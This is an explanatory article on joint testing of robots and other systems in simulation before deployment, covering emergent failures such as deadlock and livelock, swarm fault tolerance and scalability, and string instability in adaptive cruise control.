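# Testing robots together with other systems in simulation before deployment

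## What emergent properties are and why robots are tested together

Joint testing in simulation means running a robot, before deployment, in a computer model of its future workplace with the other machines it will encounter there, or models of them. This computer model, called a simulated operational environment, includes the workplace's people, machines, networks and infrastructure. Developers of warehouse robots, driverless cars and aircraft collision avoidance systems all do some version of this because machines that work correctly on their own can fail when they operate together, even if there are only two of them.

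Two delivery robots might share a hospital corridor that is 20 metres long and just wide enough for one of them. Both run the same software, which tells them to drive towards the goal at one metre per second and, if anything stands within a metre ahead, to stop until it moves. The maker tests one robot in an empty corridor, then with a trolley that a porter wheels away, then with a nurse who steps aside, and it passes every time. But if the two robots enter from opposite ends at the same moment, they stop a metre apart after nine and a half seconds. Both are following their rule, so each waits for the other to move until a person comes or the batteries run out.

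The standoff is an emergent property: a behaviour of a group of interacting systems that no member shows when run alone. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues define emergence more strictly in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*. They call a behaviour of the whole emergent if explaining it takes concepts that have no place in a description of the isolated parts. The standoff qualifies because explaining it takes the concept of a robot waiting for another robot that is waiting for it. The combined weight of two robots on a lift floor is only a sum, so they call it resultant instead. They don't define emergence by surprise, because a standoff that surprised a novice but not an expert would then be emergent only to the novice.

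According to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, a system's complexity comes from how its parts interact, not from how many it has. Emergence can also be useful, and people build robot teams because the team can do things its members cannot. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) therefore says testers should show both that the wanted group behaviour is reliable and that unwanted group behaviour is unlikely.

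### What analysis can predict and what only running the system finds

A competent engineer would quickly spot the corridor problem on paper, and might add a rule that after waiting ten seconds, a robot backs out to its own end and tries again once the way looks clear. If both robots follow this rule, they both wait ten seconds, back out, see a clear corridor and drive in again, and they can repeat this indefinitely. If one of them waits fifteen seconds instead, it sees the other back away and drives through. So the repaired software works when the other robot waits longer, but fails when both robots run identical copies. An engineer could predict this on paper too, but it takes more thought, and the outcome now depends on timing.

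Kopetz and colleagues give the example of a seat reservation system that runs two types of program. Type A locks the payment record and then the seat record, while type B locks them in the opposite order. Any number of programs of the same type can run together indefinitely. When both types run together, the system sometimes stops permanently because one program holds the payment record and waits for the seat record, while another holds the seat record and waits for the payment record. Computer scientists had fully explained this problem by about 1970. An engineer who reads both programs can prove that the stoppage is possible, but nobody can predict which run it will happen on, because that depends on which program reaches which lock first. A test will pass if the timing during that test doesn't cause a stoppage.

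Reading the robots' programs becomes impractical as the group grows. *The Singularity Theory of Concurrent Programs* (2025) attributes the core difficulty to the number of joint states, which rises exponentially with the number of processes. Suppose a robot can stand in any of 100 places. Two robots then have 10,000 joint positions, and ten robots have 10^20. A computer that checked a billion positions a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all, and this count leaves out speed, battery charge and each robot's goal.

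Philosophers and engineers call behaviour weakly emergent if it follows entirely from a system's parts but can be worked out only by simulation. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argues that the label reflects ignorance, since traffic jams look emergent only until somebody writes down a good theory of traffic. The Engineering Professors' Council also uses traffic as its example in *Understanding emergence in complex engineering systems*, and describes such behaviour as predictable in theory but impossible to compute in practice. Rushby is probably right about the philosophy, but a developer with a delivery date has to work with the theories that exist now and run the system to learn the rest.

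A further difficulty with robots, unlike most software, is that they can affect one another without exchanging messages, when one changes the physical surroundings and another senses the change. Kopetz and colleagues call this a stigmergic information flow, or a hidden channel if the designers do not know of it. For example, a floor-washing robot leaves a wet patch, and a delivery robot stops because its laser scanner misreads the reflection. A record of messages between the two would not show this, and someone reading either machine's specification would have no reason to look for it.

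### Mogul's classes of misbehaviour

Group failures take different forms, and the most useful names for them here come from *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006). In that paper, the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul called for research into failures that arise when sound components run together, and proposed sorting them by what the whole system does. The robot examples below are illustrations.

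| Class | What the group does | A robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Thrashing | It spends its effort on switching between tasks and gets little work done | Robots with low batteries keep displacing one another from two chargers and spend the shift driving to and fro |
| Unwanted synchronisation | Events that ought to be independent happen at the same moment | Twenty cleaning robots start the night fully charged, and all need the same four chargers at 3 a.m. |
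| Oscillation | It swings back and forth between states | Every robot picks the emptier of two aisles, so the crowd moves from one aisle to the other and back |
| Deadlock | Each member waits for another and none can proceed | Two robots meet in the narrow corridor and stop |
| Livelock | Members keep reacting to one another without making progress | The same two robots back out and re-enter together, again and again |
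| Phase change | A small change in conditions tips it into a different mode | A warehouse floor that runs smoothly with 40 robots jams with 42 |

Oscillation and livelock can overlap. The corridor robots with equal timers are in livelock, but they also swing back and forth. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis on warehouse robots, defines oscillation as a recurring pattern and livelock as activity without progress, whether or not it repeats. *Asynchronous Networks* (2017), a mathematical treatment, instead defines livelock as a repeating cycle. For testing, the practical difference is that robots crowding from aisle to aisle still deliver parcels, though slowly, while robots in livelock deliver none.

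When a seminar at Brown University discussed Mogul's paper, a student, Steve Gomez (2009), objected in *11/3 Reviews* that ants and car drivers act without knowledge of the whole, but software has an architect who generally does have a view of the whole, so an "emergent" failure may just be a bug that the architect missed. This is hard to dispute for a program written by one team, but it fits robots less well. A hospital may buy its delivery robots from one company, its cleaning robots from another and its lifts from a third, and none of the three employs an architect for the combined system.

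Rushby observes that most of the cases in Mogul's paper come from operating systems and networks, and that they concern lost speed or fairness more than outright failure. With robots, the same classes of problem can have physical consequences. For example, a deadlock between two vehicles can block a street.

### Kinds of simulation

Simulations used for joint tests differ in whether the other machines react, and separately in how much of the tested robot is real.

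In closed-loop simulation, the other machines react to the tested robot. If it brakes, the simulated car behind it may brake, swerve or hit it. In log replay, the other machines repeat recorded movements whatever the tested robot does. Replay takes few resources and uses real data, so it is good for checking, for instance, whether new vision software detects a pedestrian that the old version missed. It also has plenty of data to draw on. Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz (2022), in *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, mention an earlier survey of automated driving that listed 37 public datasets for open-loop testing, which includes log replay, and 22 virtual environments for closed-loop testing.

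A recording of a robot cannot react to other robots. Suppose robot A is tested against a recording of robot B crossing the empty corridor. A sees B coming and stops, but the recorded B continues at a metre per second, straight through A, and the simulator logs a collision that the real B would have avoided. If the recording instead comes from a day when B met a nurse and paused for eight seconds, A waits, and after the pause the recorded B again drives through it. The deadlock cannot form in either run, because it requires each robot to wait for the other. Replay also misses any other property that depends on reaction, including the livelock and the crowds that swing between aisles. It can still show coincidences that need no reaction, such as twenty robots all heading for the chargers at 3 a.m. because they all started at the same hour.

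Simulation tests can include more or less of the real robot. In software-in-the-loop testing, developers run the robot's actual software against simulated hardware and surroundings. They can run many copies at once, often faster than real time. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they connect actual hardware, such as the control computer, and feed it simulated surroundings. The test must then run in real time, but it includes the equipment's true delays, and the seat reservation example shows how much a small delay can matter. Either method can be closed-loop or not.

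Testers can also combine real and simulated equipment. *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (2026) describes set-ups in which some of the communicating control computers are real and the rest are simulated. A harness around each real computer checks that computer's behaviour, while a separate monitor watches all the traffic between the parts to check properties of the whole system. This division makes sense because neither harness would detect a problem in the corridor example.

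OmniCAV, a project with British government funding, applies the idea to driverless cars. Its simulation reproduces a real 32-kilometre loop of road in Oxfordshire, including the traffic lights and the noise in the satellite positioning signal. Testers connect as much of a vehicle's actual software and hardware as they can, then add simulated weather and other road users. Nicholas Moylan, in *Testing for emergent behaviours in complex systems*, argues that checking every component against its specification is far from enough for such vehicles. Moylan works for a simulation company and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the corridor example supports it.

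In closed-loop simulation, the reactions are only as realistic as the models that produce them, and people are especially hard to model. Inaccurate models are one source of the reality gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in use.

### Why combinations outrun testing

Suppose a hospital has ten kinds of system that can affect one another, such as delivery robots, cleaning robots, lifts and automatic doors. Ten kinds make 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs and 10 × 9 × 8 ÷ 6 = 120 triples. In total, there are 1,013 possible groups of two or more kinds. This total excludes meetings between two machines of the same kind, like the one in the corridor.

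Testing robots only in pairs can miss faults that appear in larger groups. Under a rule many American drivers know, cars that arrive at a four-way stop together give way to the car on their right. With two or three cars, at least one driver has nobody on the right and goes first, but with four, everyone has somebody on the right and nobody may move. Testing every pair and every triple would therefore reveal no fault. *Asynchronous Networks* uses the four-car standoff as an example of total deadlock, and adds that deadlocks are often very hard to find in complex networks because the simultaneous arrival that sets them off may be rare.

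Rushby describes another way that testing components in pairs can miss problems. Engineers verify that components A and B work together, and that A and C do too. They then install all three, and some behaviour of C that nobody had considered, perhaps the way it fails, disrupts the interaction between A and B, even though each component still meets its specification. Rushby notes that this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

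Conditions can also vary within a single group. One triple might have between one and five machines of each kind (125 possibilities), ten patterns of arrival, and either normal working or one of three faults for each kind (64 possibilities). That makes 80,000 tests for the triple and 9.6 million for all 120 triples. At a minute per test, a team working day and night with real machines would need about 18 years, while a thousand simulations running in parallel at ordinary speed would finish in a week. This time saving is most of the practical case for simulation. The estimate is conservative, because a real hospital has far more than ten arrival patterns and many group failures take longer than a minute to develop.

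The standard way for software testers to reduce such numbers is combinatorial testing, in which they choose a small set of tests that still covers, for example, every pair of parameter values at least once. This saves a great deal of work, but it assumes that any problem will appear in small combinations, and the four cars are a case where that assumption fails.

### How much research tests robots together

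*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura et al., 2026), the broadest recent survey of the field, maps 247 papers on robot testing to the standard categories of software testing. Of the 59 papers it classes under test environments, 43 concern simulation and 13 the real world. The survey does not count tests of several robots separately. By a rough count, it cites about fifteen works on robot teams, formations, scalability and multi-robot field trials, or 6 percent of the total if all of them are among the 247. Most of the rest deal with one robot, a part of one, or methods for testing one.

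The test categories are part of the reason. Chur and colleagues take their test levels from software engineering. These cover units of code, integration of components, the whole robot, and acceptance by the customer, in that order. Their running example is a single robot that waits on tables among people. No level is specifically for testing that robot with a second one from another maker.

They also found no papers that explicitly target load testing in robotics, where a tester raises the workload step by step until performance breaks down. Load testing is the obvious way to look for a phase change, such as a floor that runs with 40 robots but jams with 42. Two works they cite do study how robot systems scale with the number of robots, though.

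These counts cover only published research, and companies may well do more joint testing than they publish. The literature contains little evidence on this. Araujo and colleagues reviewed 195 studies of testing for robots and autonomous systems and found very limited evidence that the methods had been useful in industry.

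## Laboratory robots and how a joint test is built

The fullest published accounts of joint tests come from laboratories, where researchers can run small, cheap robots again and again and write up the failures. The tests differ in detail, but most follow roughly the same steps. For the two delivery robots in the hospital corridor, they would look like this:

1. List every system the robot will meet. Besides the second delivery robot, that includes the porter, the nurse, the lift and the floor washer that leaves wet patches.
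2. Run the real software of each system, or a model where the software is unavailable. The hospital can probably get the delivery robots' code from their maker, but it may have to model the lift.
3. State what the group must do and must never do, in terms a computer can check. "The robots should not get stuck" might become "no robot stands still in a corridor for more than 60 seconds".
4. Vary the numbers, the timing and the faults, for example by having the two robots enter the corridor at different moments.
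5. Repeat the test with real robots in a laboratory and then at the site, against the same conditions.

### Writing group behaviour down as numbers

Stating the conditions is difficult, especially for a swarm, a group of robots that each act on what they sense nearby, with no central controller. Nobody programs the swarm's overall behaviour directly. As Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues point out in *AERoS* (2023), the ISO standards for service and industrial robots are little help because they cover individual robots and leave out whatever arises at the level of the swarm.

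AERoS is their process for filling that gap. They adapted it from a University of York guide to the safety of machine learning. Their example is a swarm of robots that takes in, stores and returns jackets in a public cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The process has six stages, and developers return to an earlier one whenever they find a problem.

| Stage | What the developers do | Cloakroom example |
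|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Describe the swarm and its surroundings, and identify hazards of the whole swarm | Robots could block a critical path |
| Requirements | Turn the hazards into measurable limits | Fewer than 10 percent of the robots may stand still outside the delivery site |
| Data management | Decide which conditions the tests must cover and how to measure success | Repeat every simulation with communication faults; count a box as delivered only when all four feet are in the zone |
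| Modelling | Write the rules each robot follows, and test whether the group does its job | Cap each robot's speed to keep collisions within the limit |
| Verification | Check the group against the requirements | Simulate robots with faulty wheels; calculate how long robots are likely to stand still |
| Deployment | Put the rules on the real robots and test them in realistic settings | Run the swarm in a storage area where it cannot get in the way of emergency services |

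The requirements for the cloakroom swarm are measurable. In a day without faults, the swarm must have fewer than one collision at over 0.5 metres per second. A robot counts as stationary once it has not moved for ten seconds, and every robot outside the delivery site must move at least every 100 seconds. Within three metres of a guest, robots must travel at less than 0.25 metres per second. Fewer than five robots may ask a trained worker for help at the same time, and only one may ask a guest. Tests of a single robot could never check the last two limits, because asking for help is the right behaviour for one stuck robot but would overwhelm the staff if forty robots did it at once.

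Many of the limits have versions that allow for faults. If half the robots lose the motors on half their wheels, the number of stationary robots must not rise by 10 percent or more. The same limit applies if a tenth of the swarm loses all communication. Abeywickrama and colleagues include these cases because a swarm has so many parts that several faults can be expected at any one time.

A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the researchers then validated all but one of them in a 3D simulation of their four-metre-square laboratory. They did not validate the requirement that the swarm operate only where people carry devices that tell the robots where the people are. This is a major omission for a cloakroom, since some guests will surely put the device down or forget it.

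AERoS covers such concerns in its deployment stage, when developers write an Erroneous Behaviour Log. The log lists the gaps they expect between the tests and everyday use, and the differences in behaviour that may result. Guests without devices would be an obvious entry. Developers then test the physical swarm in realistic settings, with a way to shut down the whole swarm in an emergency. Writing the log first makes surprising behaviour harder to explain away, because anyone can check whether the developers predicted it.

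Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues later tested two of the requirements more fully in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024). They used five robots that wander randomly around an arena 3.7 metres square, looking for three carriers to take to a delivery zone. Robots may never enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time may enter the amber strip around it. Fewer than 10 percent may be stationary outside the delivery zone. With five robots, 10 percent is half a robot, so a single robot that pauses for eleven seconds breaks the rule. In a swarm of 50, four could stand still without breaking it. The same percentage is therefore much stricter for a small test swarm than for the full-sized one.

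The researchers used a simple simulation, a detailed one, a mathematical model and real robots. They ran the simple simulation 1,000 times and the detailed one ten times, for 200 seconds each time. In the simple simulation, robots recognise every object perfectly, and carriers vanish once a robot delivers them. In the detailed one, carriers stay where the robots leave them, so the delivery zone fills up. If clutter there pushed robots back towards the fire exit, only the ten detailed runs could show it. The 1,000 simple runs add up to more than 55 hours, but each starts over, so problems that take longer than 200 seconds to develop would never appear.

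The mathematical model takes its probabilities from both simulations, and a program called a model checker explores all its states. To keep the number of states manageable, the researchers averaged the data over all the runs and sorted the probabilities into five bands. This is a sensible way to estimate how long robots usually spend searching or avoiding one another. It is less suited to checking that something never happens, because an average can hide a single run in which two robots crowded the exit.

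### Testing rovers and a command centre

*Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* applies its mix of real and simulated equipment to a group whose members, unlike the cloakroom robots, have different roles. Rovers fetch goods from a dangerous area, and a command centre directs them. The area contains exclusion zones, such as cliff edges, that destroy any rover that enters. The centre sends out more rovers than there are items to allow for losses, and it can reassign a lost rover's item to another rover. The basic pass condition is that enough rovers reach the goods by one deadline and enough return with items by a later one, so the mission can succeed even if individual rovers fail.

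The testers start with software-in-the-loop testing. A simulation intercepts the commands that each rover's software sends to its motors, calculates where the wheels would have taken the rover, and feeds that position back to the software as if it came from a satellite. Because the rovers find their own routes, the testers cannot script the inputs in advance, so the test system chooses each input based on what the rovers have just done. If a rover is destroyed, the system removes it and continues the test.

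In the main reported test, three rovers had to collect three items, and the group would pass if at least two rovers survived and all the items came back. Five seconds into the test, the testers froze the satellite position that one rover received. The rover drove on and entered an exclusion zone. Just under five seconds later, the command centre reassigned its item to another rover, and the group passed. The whole test took 75 seconds.

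The lost rover also passed its separate checks on approach, pickup and return. The testers had written those checks to accept the loss of a rover as a possible ending, which is reasonable for a mission that expects losses. But someone reading only the individual results would see three passes for a wrecked machine. Only the check on the whole group showed whether the mission had worked.

The testers also varied the distance to the goods and the first deadline:

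| Distance | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 20 s | Pass |
| 15 steps | 20 s | Pass |
| 15 steps | 10 s | Fail |
| 25 steps | 20 s | Fail |

These failures confirm that the check works, but they show little about emergence, because a rover that is too slow for the distance would be late even if it were operating alone. The most useful discovery was also a fault in individual rovers, which could not follow the route when only one path led around an exclusion zone.

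In the real-world version of the test, the testers would use complete rovers, the actual communication link and real satellite positioning, and would simulate only the staff who start the mission. Much of the specification could stay the same, so a difference in the results would more likely come from the equipment and surroundings than from a change in what counts as passing. *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* reports results only for the software version, so the comparison has yet to be made.

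### Two robots that predict each other

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, works with robots that carry a simulator of themselves and their surroundings. Winfield and Blackmore (2021) explain in *Experiments in Artificial Culture* that such a robot typically simulates 30 possible next actions every half second, each ten seconds into the future, and uses the predicted results to choose one.

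The robot also has to predict what others will do. In a first experiment, it had to get down a corridor past five robots that could only avoid obstacles. It assumed that each would keep its current speed and direction unless something was in the way. Winfield (2018) reports in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* that the chance of another robot coming too close fell to zero, though the robot's route was slightly longer.

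Winfield and colleagues then had two of these predicting robots approach each other head on. Both used the same simulator, and each modelled the other as continuing in a straight line. If one turned first, the other could usually get past. But if both turned towards the same side at the same moment, both predictions were wrong and the robots blocked each other again, as people sometimes do when they try to sidestep each other on a pavement.

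In five runs, the robots passed normally four times and danced once. Winfield and Blackmore give the same rate for real robots. In Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018), Winfield describes a further series of simulated trials, of which between one in ten and one in five produced a dance. In one trial, each robot turned five times before they got past each other. Winfield thought small random differences in the robots' starting directions almost certainly explained why only some trials led to a dance, but did not yet know what ended the dance.

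The dance is a short livelock, and it shows why running the real software matters. The robots in the corridor experiment were stand-ins for people, and they mostly carried on in a straight line, as the predicting robot assumed. A second predicting robot doesn't do this, so a developer who tested the design only against simple stand-ins would have found no problem, however many runs they did.

To catch livelock, in which robots keep moving but make no progress, testers need a condition about progress, for example that every robot must get closer to its goal within a set time. A rule that no robot may stand still for more than 60 seconds would catch the standoff in the hospital corridor but miss livelock, however long it lasted. The cloakroom limits on stationary robots have the same gap.

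Five runs are also very few. If a dance happens once in ten meetings, five runs have a 59 percent chance of missing it, and 29 runs are needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Relying on the dance to end by itself is also risky when nobody knows why it does, because a software change or a narrower corridor might remove whatever ends it.

Winfield saw another kind of indecision when a robot with the same type of simulator had to rescue two others that were heading for danger. In three of five trials, it set off towards one and then switched to the other. Winfield attributes this partly to the robot reconsidering its choice about once a second. Frequent replanning is normally a strength, but it can also make a robot abandon a good plan because of a small change in what others are doing.

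### How one broken robot holds back a swarm

In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) examined the common claim that swarms are robust because they have many interchangeable robots and no leader to lose. They worked through the possible faults one at a time for a swarm that stays together by radio, travels to a beacon and surrounds it. Across 30 combinations of six faults and five group behaviours, the fault had no effect on the swarm in 15, a minor effect in nine and a serious effect in six.

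All six serious cases involve a robot that can no longer travel but whose radio still works. Total power loss is the least serious fault, because the other robots steer around the dead one. Winfield and Nembrini still concluded that swarms are robust, except to partial failures, which they warned needed a remedy.

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, then induced failures deliberately in a swarm of ten e-pucks, which are miniature two-wheeled robots. These used infrared light in place of radio. Their rules are simple:

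- Each robot flashes, and detects the flashes of others. It turns away from anything too close.
- If it has not had to turn away for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards its estimate of the middle of the swarm.
- If it can see the beacon, it keeps a slightly larger distance from its neighbours.

The first two rules hold the group together, and the third moves it. Robots at the front see the beacon, while those behind are in the front robots' shadow, so the front robots turn away from the rear ones slightly sooner than the rear ones turn away from them. As a result, the whole group drifts towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. The drift is a clear case of a useful emergent property, because no robot can sense the beacon's direction and the effect needs at least five robots.

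If one robot's motors fail but its electronics keep working, it stops moving but goes on flashing. Its neighbours cannot tell that it is broken, so they still treat it as part of the swarm, and it pulls their estimate of the swarm's middle back towards itself. Whenever a nearby robot has gone 2.5 seconds without avoiding another robot, it may turn back. The swarm gets away only when its drift towards the beacon overcomes the broken robot's pull, and a healthy robot may stay behind, circling the broken one. If the broken robot had lost all power, it would have stopped flashing and would not have drawn the others back.

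Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the swarm took to leave the failed robots behind, with ten runs for each case:

| Failure | Average time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance unhindered) | 328 s |
| One robot, all power lost | 387 s |
| Two robots, all power lost | 453 s |
| One robot, motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 s; the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs |

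A robot with broken motors delayed the swarm by about nine minutes, while one that had completely failed delayed it by one minute. With two broken-motor robots, the swarm stopped functioning in four of ten runs and left up to three working robots behind in the other six. A tester who simulated breakdowns by switching robots off would have seen only the mild cases.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

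The belief that larger swarms are more robust rests on a simple calculation. If each robot has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the swarm works as long as one robot does, a swarm of ten fails only when all ten do. The chance of that is one in ten billion, and each extra robot makes it ten times smaller.

The mistake is to assume that one robot is enough. Bjerknes and Winfield instead use a k-out-of-N model, in which at least k of the N robots must be working. If r is the chance that any one robot still works at time t, the chance that the swarm works is

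P = Σ C(N, i) × r^i × (1 − r)^(N − i), summed from i = k to i = N.

Each term is the chance that exactly i robots are working, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which ones. They take r = e^(−t/M), where M is a robot's average time before failure. They had no systematic figures for e-pucks, so they set M at eight hours, based on a two-year study of 13 robots from three manufacturers.

With ten robots and k = 5, the formula gives a 99.5 percent chance that the swarm still works after 100 minutes, by which time it has travelled about 12 metres. The chance falls to 92 percent after 200 minutes and 71 percent after 300. At this stage more robots would help, because a swarm of 20 could lose 15 and keep working.

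Anchoring changes this in two ways. First, the swarm can tolerate far fewer failures. A swarm of ten robots always recovered from one motor failure but often not from two, so Bjerknes and Winfield set k at 90 percent of N. Second, a larger swarm takes longer to leave a broken robot behind, because its width grows with the square root of N and its speed falls with the square root of N. The time is therefore proportional to N. Ten robots needed 879 seconds, so Bjerknes and Winfield allow 87.9 seconds per robot.

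The swarm then has to get away from one broken robot before too many others break. The formula gives these figures:

| Robots | Time to get away | Failures expected in that time | Failures tolerated | Chance the swarm works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 min | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 147 min | 26 | 10 | under 0.1% |

Doubling the size of a swarm doubles the number of failures it can tolerate, but nearly quadruples the expected number of failures, because twice as many robots have twice as long to fail. Above about 35 robots, expected failures exceed the number the swarm can tolerate. More reliable robots raise this limit. If M rises from eight hours to 24, the largest swarm with a 90 percent chance of working grows from about 20 robots to 70.

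There is little reason to trust the exact figures. Bjerknes and Winfield took both the 90 percent and the 87.9 seconds from trials with ten robots, and they admit that the 90 percent may not hold for larger swarms. They argue that the time grows with N because of the distance a swarm has to travel, but most of the 879 seconds came from the anchor's pull, and they did not measure whether that part grows at the same rate. The model is also pessimistic because it treats every breakdown as a motor failure, while the eight-hour average covers breakdowns of all kinds.

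The main argument still holds despite these objections. Bjerknes and Winfield point out that one counterexample is enough to show that swarms are not automatically robust, and theirs has only ten robots. The argument applies to swarms whose members must work as a team. Where each robot can do the job alone, as when robots fetch separate items, extra robots are closer to being real spares.

Bjerknes and Winfield think large swarms will need something like an immune system, in which robots detect a faulty neighbour and stop it from affecting the rest. Detection is the hard part because the neighbours cannot sense anything wrong with the broken e-puck. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) instead deals with gradual faults before they become failures. In almost all the cases tested, this worked at least as well as waiting for the failure, but it cannot help when a motor burns out without warning.

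### Moving from simulation to hardware and then outdoors

A swarm that works with ten robots may fail with 40, but tests on hardware usually use fewer robots than tests in simulation. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), the simulations used between 8 and 48 e-pucks, while the physical experiments used eight. The physical experiments added changes in lighting, uneven friction, communication delays and robots whose identifying tags were hidden from the camera. Because the larger groups ran only in simulation, without these disturbances, neither stage would reveal a problem that occurs only when 40 robots run on a floor with uneven friction.

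Few research teams get as far as a site trial. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) looked at 330 recent conference papers on swarms and groups of robots. Only 8 percent included any outdoor experiment, and only 1 percent involved outdoor swarms of more than three drones.

In the researchers' own outdoor trials, each drone calculated the space it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast the result. If that space overlapped with another drone's, the drone took avoiding action. The researchers had to change the method before it would work on real aircraft, because the original Python code was too slow for the drones' small computers and the radios were too unreliable for a central computer to coordinate the drones. They made 140 outdoor flights, including six swarm flights with eight drones, and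 the swarm avoided all collisions.

A full safety check took about half a second, of which broadcasting took 300 to 500 milliseconds. The drones share one radio network that handles messages in the order they arrive, so messages wait longer as the swarm grows. A test of one drone would measure how fast it calculates, but not the longer broadcasting delay, which depends on how many other drones are transmitting.

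## Cars with adaptive cruise control following one another

Adaptive cruise control uses forward-facing sensors, usually radar, to keep a car a set time behind the one ahead. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a gap of 1.5 seconds is 45 metres. In a line of cars using adaptive cruise control, a slight slowdown at the front can lead to heavy braking at the back, even though every car is keeping its distance as designed.

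Suppose the car ahead slows from 30 to 28 metres per second. Its follower's target gap shrinks from 45 metres to 42, so the gap can close by three metres while the follower adjusts. If the follower reacts gently and the gap has closed by four metres by the time it reaches 28, it has to drop below 28 to regain the extra metre. The next car then faces a bigger slowdown than the first follower did, even though every car still has about 40 metres of clear road in front of it.

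A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car. This depends on the gap between cars and on how strongly each car reacts. For simple controllers, there is an exact condition for string stability.

### When a slowdown grows

A common model of adaptive cruise control is

acceleration = a(gap − T × speed) + b(speed difference)

where T is the time gap, the speed difference is the speed of the car ahead minus the car's own, and a and b set how strongly the car reacts to each error. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, use this model with two additions, a fixed gap at standstill and a delay. The fixed gap makes no difference to stability, but the delay does.

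Let u be the speed of the car ahead and v the speed of the follower, both measured from the steady cruising speed. The gap changes at the rate u − v, so differentiating the model once gives

v″ = a(u − v − Tv′) + b(u′ − v′)

If u swings smoothly up and down at ω radians per second, the follower settles into a swing at the same rate. The square of its size, relative to the swing of the car ahead, is

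R² = (a² + b²ω²) / ((a − ω²)² + (aT + b)²ω²)

The swing does not grow if the bottom of this fraction is at least as large as the top. Multiplying out the bottom and subtracting the top leaves

ω²(ω² + a²T² + 2abT − 2a) ≥ 0

The bracket is smallest for very slow swings, where ω² is almost zero. For the inequality to hold at every rate, a²T² + 2abT must therefore be at least 2a. Dividing by a gives the condition:

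aT² + 2bT ≥ 2

With a = 0.1, b = 0.3 and T = 1.5 seconds, the sum is 0.225 + 0.9 = 1.125, so the line is unstable. Swings with a period shorter than about 21 seconds die out, while slower ones grow. The fastest-growing swing has a period of about 32 seconds and grows by 7.8 percent per car, so it roughly doubles by the tenth follower and reaches ten times its original size by the 31st. In a real line, the formula would stop being accurate before then, because cars cannot brake without limit or drive at negative speeds.

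With the same a and b, lengthening the gap to T = 2.4 seconds would make the line stable, but the road would carry fewer cars. If each car takes up 7.5 metres including its standstill gap, a lane moving at 30 metres per second carries about 2,060 cars an hour at a gap of 1.5 seconds and 1,360 at 2.4. The cars could instead react about twice as strongly to speed differences (b of at least 0.59), but the ride would be jerkier.

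### The same effect with human drivers

Human drivers produce these waves too. In 2008, the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues reported an experiment in which 22 people were told to drive round a 230-metre circular track at a steady 30 km/h. The track had no junction, hill or narrowing to cause a jam. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, but according to Plus' *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, a wave then formed and travelled backwards round the ring. Some cars almost stopped, while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front.

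Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009) report in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* that the jam appeared roughly ten minutes into the run. At 30 km/h, that is about 22 laps. On a ring, a disturbance that reaches the last car passes to the first and goes round again, whereas on an open road it leaves the back of the line and the test ends. A ring of 22 cars can therefore stand in for a much longer line if the test lasts long enough.

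Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the ring experiment with one automated car among about twenty driven by people. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes how the wave formed after about 90 seconds, with every car speeding up and braking in turn. The automated car then smoothed it out, and the wave came back when a person took over the controls again at the end. This is good evidence that the car's controller, rather than chance, had removed the wave.

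### Seven commercial systems on the road

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles to find out whether the systems already on sale damp waves or amplify them. Most tests used two cars. The leader drove set speed patterns, such as alternating between 55 and 49 mph, and the tested car followed with its cruise control on. The manufacturers keep their control software secret, so the researchers found the values of a, b, T and the delay that best reproduced each car's recorded speed.

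All seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap setting. Putting the 14 sets of fitted values into the condition above, assuming no delay, gives sums between 0.30 and 0.90, well below the 2 required for stability. The longest settings had gaps of about two seconds, but that wasn't enough to make up for the cars' weak reactions to speed differences.

The researchers then checked the prediction with a line of eight cars. A robotic car led at 50 mph, and seven identical cars followed with their adaptive cruise control set to the shortest following distance. When the leader slowed to 44 mph, each follower braked harder than the one ahead. The seventh dropped below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its cruise control, so the system returned control to the driver.

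If the growth was even, each car slowed by about 23 percent more than the one ahead. The first follower would then have slowed by 7.4 mph when the leader slowed by 6 mph. A test driver in that car would not have noticed a problem, and neither would anyone checking whether it kept a safe distance.

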